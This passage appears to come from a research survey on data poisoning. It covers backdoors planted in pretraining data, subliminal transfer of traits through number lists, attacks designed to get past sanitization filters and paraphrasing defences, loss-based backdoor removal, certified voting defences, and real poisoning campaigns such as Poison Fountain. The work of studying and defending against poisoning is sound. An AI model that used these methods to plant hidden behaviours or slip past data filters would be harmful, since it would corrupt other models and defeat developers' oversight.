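Some planted behaviours have survived later training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which three of four attacks on pretraining data had measurable effects after later training. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with forbidden requests, did not persist as strongly. But poisoned data made up 0.1% of the pretraining data in that experiment, about 600 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*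 (2026) cites work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training on clean data, but these were planted by fine-tuning rather than during pretraining. Neither result shows that 250 documents in the pretraining data can plant a behaviour that lasts.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Training data can also change a model's behaviour when no item looks wrong, even to an expert. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who named this effect subliminal learning. The experimenters told a language model, the teacher, to love cats and then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the answers made up of numbers and separators, and fine-tuned another model, the student, on them. In some cases, the student then named cats as its favourite animal much more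 often than before.

Part of the signal may lie in how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the numbers in such lists with random ones that matched the teacher's frequencies. Students trained on these lists still showed 40–92% of the original effect in one family of small models, and 5–36% in another. Checking lists one at a time can't detect this kind of signal, because it exists only in the dataset as a whole.

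Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started training from different random values. Tang and colleagues found some, but it was much weaker than between copies of the same model. When teacher and student were copies, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in their starting values and in the order of their training data, only 19% of students did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

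The result also depends on the instructions given with the question. Nief and colleagues trained a student model to prefer wolves. With the same standard instructions as in training, it named wolves in 50% of its answers. Without those instructions, it named them in 13%, close to the 9% before training.

Researchers disagree about how much the training method matters. Nief and colleagues found the effect when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original parameters fixed, but it disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead. Tang and colleagues did produce it by training all the parameters of a model with 160 million. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) may explain part of the difference. It reports that the effect is typically absent when training can change every parameter freely, but can become strong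 when a penalty limits the changes. More data also strengthened the effect.

Subliminal learning seems fragile when it happens by accident. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the basic method worked in only one of four models, and it failed to pass on a more complicated belief, that AI is superior to humans. A deliberate version may be much more robust. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report an attack that worked regardless of which model produced the data and which was trained on it. It survived 11 defences that filter or alter the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They recommend examining the trained model as well as the data.

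### What accuracy on a trusted sample misses

A trusted sample normally contains ordinary inputs, on which a backdoored model behaves well. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise German traffic signs. Its accuracy was 97.9% with clean training data and 97.4% with training data that contained a simple backdoor, yet the attack succeeded on every test image with the trigger. Accuracy measured on 1,000 trusted images has a margin of error of about one percentage point, which is too large to detect this difference reliably. The network's owners also would not normally have a clean version for comparison.

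Searching for the trigger directly is impractical without some idea of what it is. Three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form a trillion possible triggers. Guessing a similar phrase may not help either, because Souly and colleagues' models mostly behaved normally when the prompt contained one instead of the real trigger.

Trusted items are more useful for repairing a model. Li and colleagues tried three existing methods that use a small clean set to remove backdoors from a trained network, without the owners needing to know the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate of ten attacks fell from 97.7% to 75.1% with the weakest method and to 20.4% with the best, which also lowered ordinary accuracy by about three percentage points. A 20% success rate is still far too high if a single successful attack would do serious damage.

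### Attackers who know the filter

Many statistical checks flag items that look unusual, so an attacker, unlike a careless annotator, has a reason to make corrupted items look normal. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studied attackers who knew which filter the data's owners used.

One study tested five filters, including ones based on an item's distance from the centre of its class, its distance from its neighbours and its training loss. The data's owners removed the most unusual 5% of each class and trained a simple linear classifier on the rest. Attacks designed without considering the filters did little harm. Attacks designed to get past them raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, with the attacker adding only 3% to the data. The poisoned items could do this without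 looking unusual individually or having a high loss.

These attackers knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, which a real attacker often would not. The damage also depends on the dataset. For two image datasets, earlier work had shown that no attack of this size could raise the error rate much if the owners combined two of the filters. Koh and colleagues considered only automatic filters, and a person reading the poisoned emails might have noticed something odd.

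Koh and colleagues found that strengthening regularization can make a model more vulnerable to poisoning, even though regularization limits how strongly the model can respond to individual items. Feng and colleagues found the same tendency in subliminal learning. A technique that helps with random errors may therefore not help with poisoning.

### Backdoors that networks learn first

Early stopping relies on networks learning the wrong labels last, but backdoors often reverse this order. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10's training images with each of nine attacks. In every case, the loss on the poisoned images fell much faster than on the others, and in six it was close to zero after two epochs. All 5,000 poisoned images shared a trigger and a class, so a network stopped at its best epoch for ordinary images would already contain the backdoor.

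The same speed can give the backdoor away. Li and colleagues' defence has three steps:

1. For the first 20 epochs, whenever an image's loss falls below 0.5, training pushes it back up. Ordinary images stay near that value, but the network learns poisoned ones so readily that their losses tend to fall below it anyway.
2. The method sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest losses.
3. For the next 80 epochs, the network trains normally on the other images, while training deliberately raises its loss on the ones set aside. This breaks the link between the trigger and its class.

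With this defence, the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, although the hardest attack still worked 29.8% of the time. Ordinary accuracy averaged 84.8%, compared with 89.1% for a network trained on clean data without the defence. When the dataset was clean, the defence lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The method works less well when very many or very few of the images are poisoned. When 70% were poisoned, two of the four attacks tested still succeeded more than 60% of the time. The method always sets aside 1% of the images, which is 500 in CIFAR-10, but Li and colleagues note that some attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned images. At least 400 of the 500 would then be clean, and the network would unlearn those too.

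Owners also have to decide which kind of corruption to look for. Early in training, accidental errors usually have high losses and backdoored items have low losses. A filter that removes high-loss items would therefore keep most of the backdoored items, which would then make up a slightly larger share of the data.

Later work has mostly confirmed the difference in speed. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found that networks usually learn poisoned items faster, and that the difference grows with the strength of the poisoning. But in some cases with BadNets, a simple and well-known attack, the loss on poisoned items was not lower than on clean ones.

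An attacker who knows about these defences could try to make poisoned items harder to tell from clean ones by how fast the network learns them. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) reports a test of such an attack, in which the defence reduced the success rate from 99.8% to 1.4%. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports a reduction from 99.99% to zero. These results are encouraging, but in both cases the same people designed the defence and the attack. The filters that Koh and colleagues studied had also looked effective until someone designed attacks to get past them.

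### Voting among separately trained models

A certified defence guarantees that no attack below a stated size can change a particular prediction, whatever the attacker's strategy. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a simple one that divides the data among many models and takes a vote of their predictions.

The method assigns each training item to one of $k$ groups by a hash of its contents, so adding or removing other items can't change its group. It then trains a separate model on each group. It classifies a new photograph by running all $k$ models and choosing the class predicted by the most models.

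Take 250 models, of which 161 vote "fox", 60 "cat" and 29 "dog". An attacker who adds one item to the dataset changes one group, and therefore at most one vote. Moving a vote from "fox" to "cat" narrows the lead by two. After 50 such changes the count is 111 to 110 and "fox" still wins, so the prediction survives any 50 added items, whatever they contain. A 51st could reverse it. In general, the number of additions or removals that a prediction is sure to survive is

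$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}_{c' < c}\right)}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$ and $n_{c'}$ the number for a rival. The term $\mathbb{1}_{c'<c}$ equals 1 if the rival would win a tie, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because the altered version may be assigned to a different group. The vote of 161 to 60 is therefore safe against only 25 altered items. A second version of the method, for attackers who can change labels but not items, assigns items to groups without using their labels. Each flipped label then affects only one model, so the vote is safe against 50 flipped labels. This version also lets every model learn from all the images without their labels, which makes the models much more accurate.

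*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. The guarantee is only that the attack can't change the prediction, which may still be wrong.

Levine and Feizi measured how large an attack could be with at least half of the test images still classified correctly. The training times below are totals for one graphics processor, calculated from their time per model.

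| Data and attack | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of a single model | Changes survived | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, items added or removed | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST, items added or removed | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10, items added or removed | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, items added or removed | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
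| CIFAR-10, labels flipped | 50 | 90.9% | 89.1% | 25 | 0.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, labels flipped | 1,000 | 89.0% | 75.8% | 392 | 5.5 hours |

(The times for flipped labels leave out the initial training on unlabelled images.)

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model trains on so little data. With 50 groups, each CIFAR-10 model trains on about 1,000 images, and the vote is right only 70% of the time. Using more models raises the largest possible guarantee, but going from 50 to 250 on CIFAR-10 made the models so inaccurate that the actual guarantee shrank. Training is fairly quick, since many small models can train at the same time, but every prediction requires running all of them.

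A guarantee against nine added images also doesn't cover the attacks that Li and colleagues describe, some of which need only 50. The vote might well withstand 50 in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove that it would.

Voting is less practical for large language models. To withstand 250 added documents, the winning answer needs a lead of about 500 votes, so there must be at least 500 models. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. Split among 500 models, that would give each one 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original. Voting is more realistic for fine-tuning, where all the models can start from the same pretrained model, if the developers trust it.

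Recent work has improved the guarantees without removing this trade-off. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if it trains each model in the most data-efficient way, but this depends on an unproven conjecture. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the method to generated text by treating the choice of each token as a separate classification.

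Levine and Feizi's formula assumes that one poisoned item is enough to change any model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many flipped labels each model can withstand. If every model in the example needed at least three flips to change its vote, the attacker would need at least 153 to reverse the result, so the prediction would survive 152 instead of 50. When the models were hard to influence, dividing the data into a few large groups gave better guarantees than using many small ones, and it should also help accuracy. So far the exact calculation works only for very wide networks and only for flipped labels.

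### Attempts outside the laboratory

At least one group has openly tried to poison the training data of commercial models. In January 2026, Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, described a project called Poison Fountain, citing a report in The Register. Its organisers ask website owners to link to pages of incorrect material, including code with subtle errors, hoping that AI companies' crawlers will collect it. The project reportedly involved five people, who were encouraged by the finding that a small number of documents can affect a model.

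That finding gives them less support than it may seem to. Souly and colleagues planted a response to one specific trigger, which ordinary text doesn't contradict. Faulty code is closer to ordinary label noise, because all the correct code in the training data contradicts it, so a few hundred pages would probably make little difference. No one appears to have published a measurement of the project's effect on any model.

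Some website owners poison data mainly to protect their sites. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a program that feeds nonsense to the scrapers that overload websites. The aim is to make scraping unprofitable, not to plant a particular behaviour in a model.

Other reports of poisoning may not involve training. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, on Schneier on Security, quotes a journalist who published an invented article that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Developers are unlikely to have retrained their models that quickly, so the chatbots probably found the article through a web search while answering. Cleaning the training data wouldn't fix this weakness.

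Planted text can affect training only if it survives the steps between a web page and the finished dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows text that outsiders add to websites as it goes through crawling, extraction and filtering. It studies whether such an attack is feasible and doesn't report a real one.

Nobody seems to know how common real attacks are. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a guide from a security vendor, found no figure for how often poisoning happens in any of the surveys or analysts' reports it checked, though a vendor would have good reason to quote one. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a random audit would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents in a large training set, and a working backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger.
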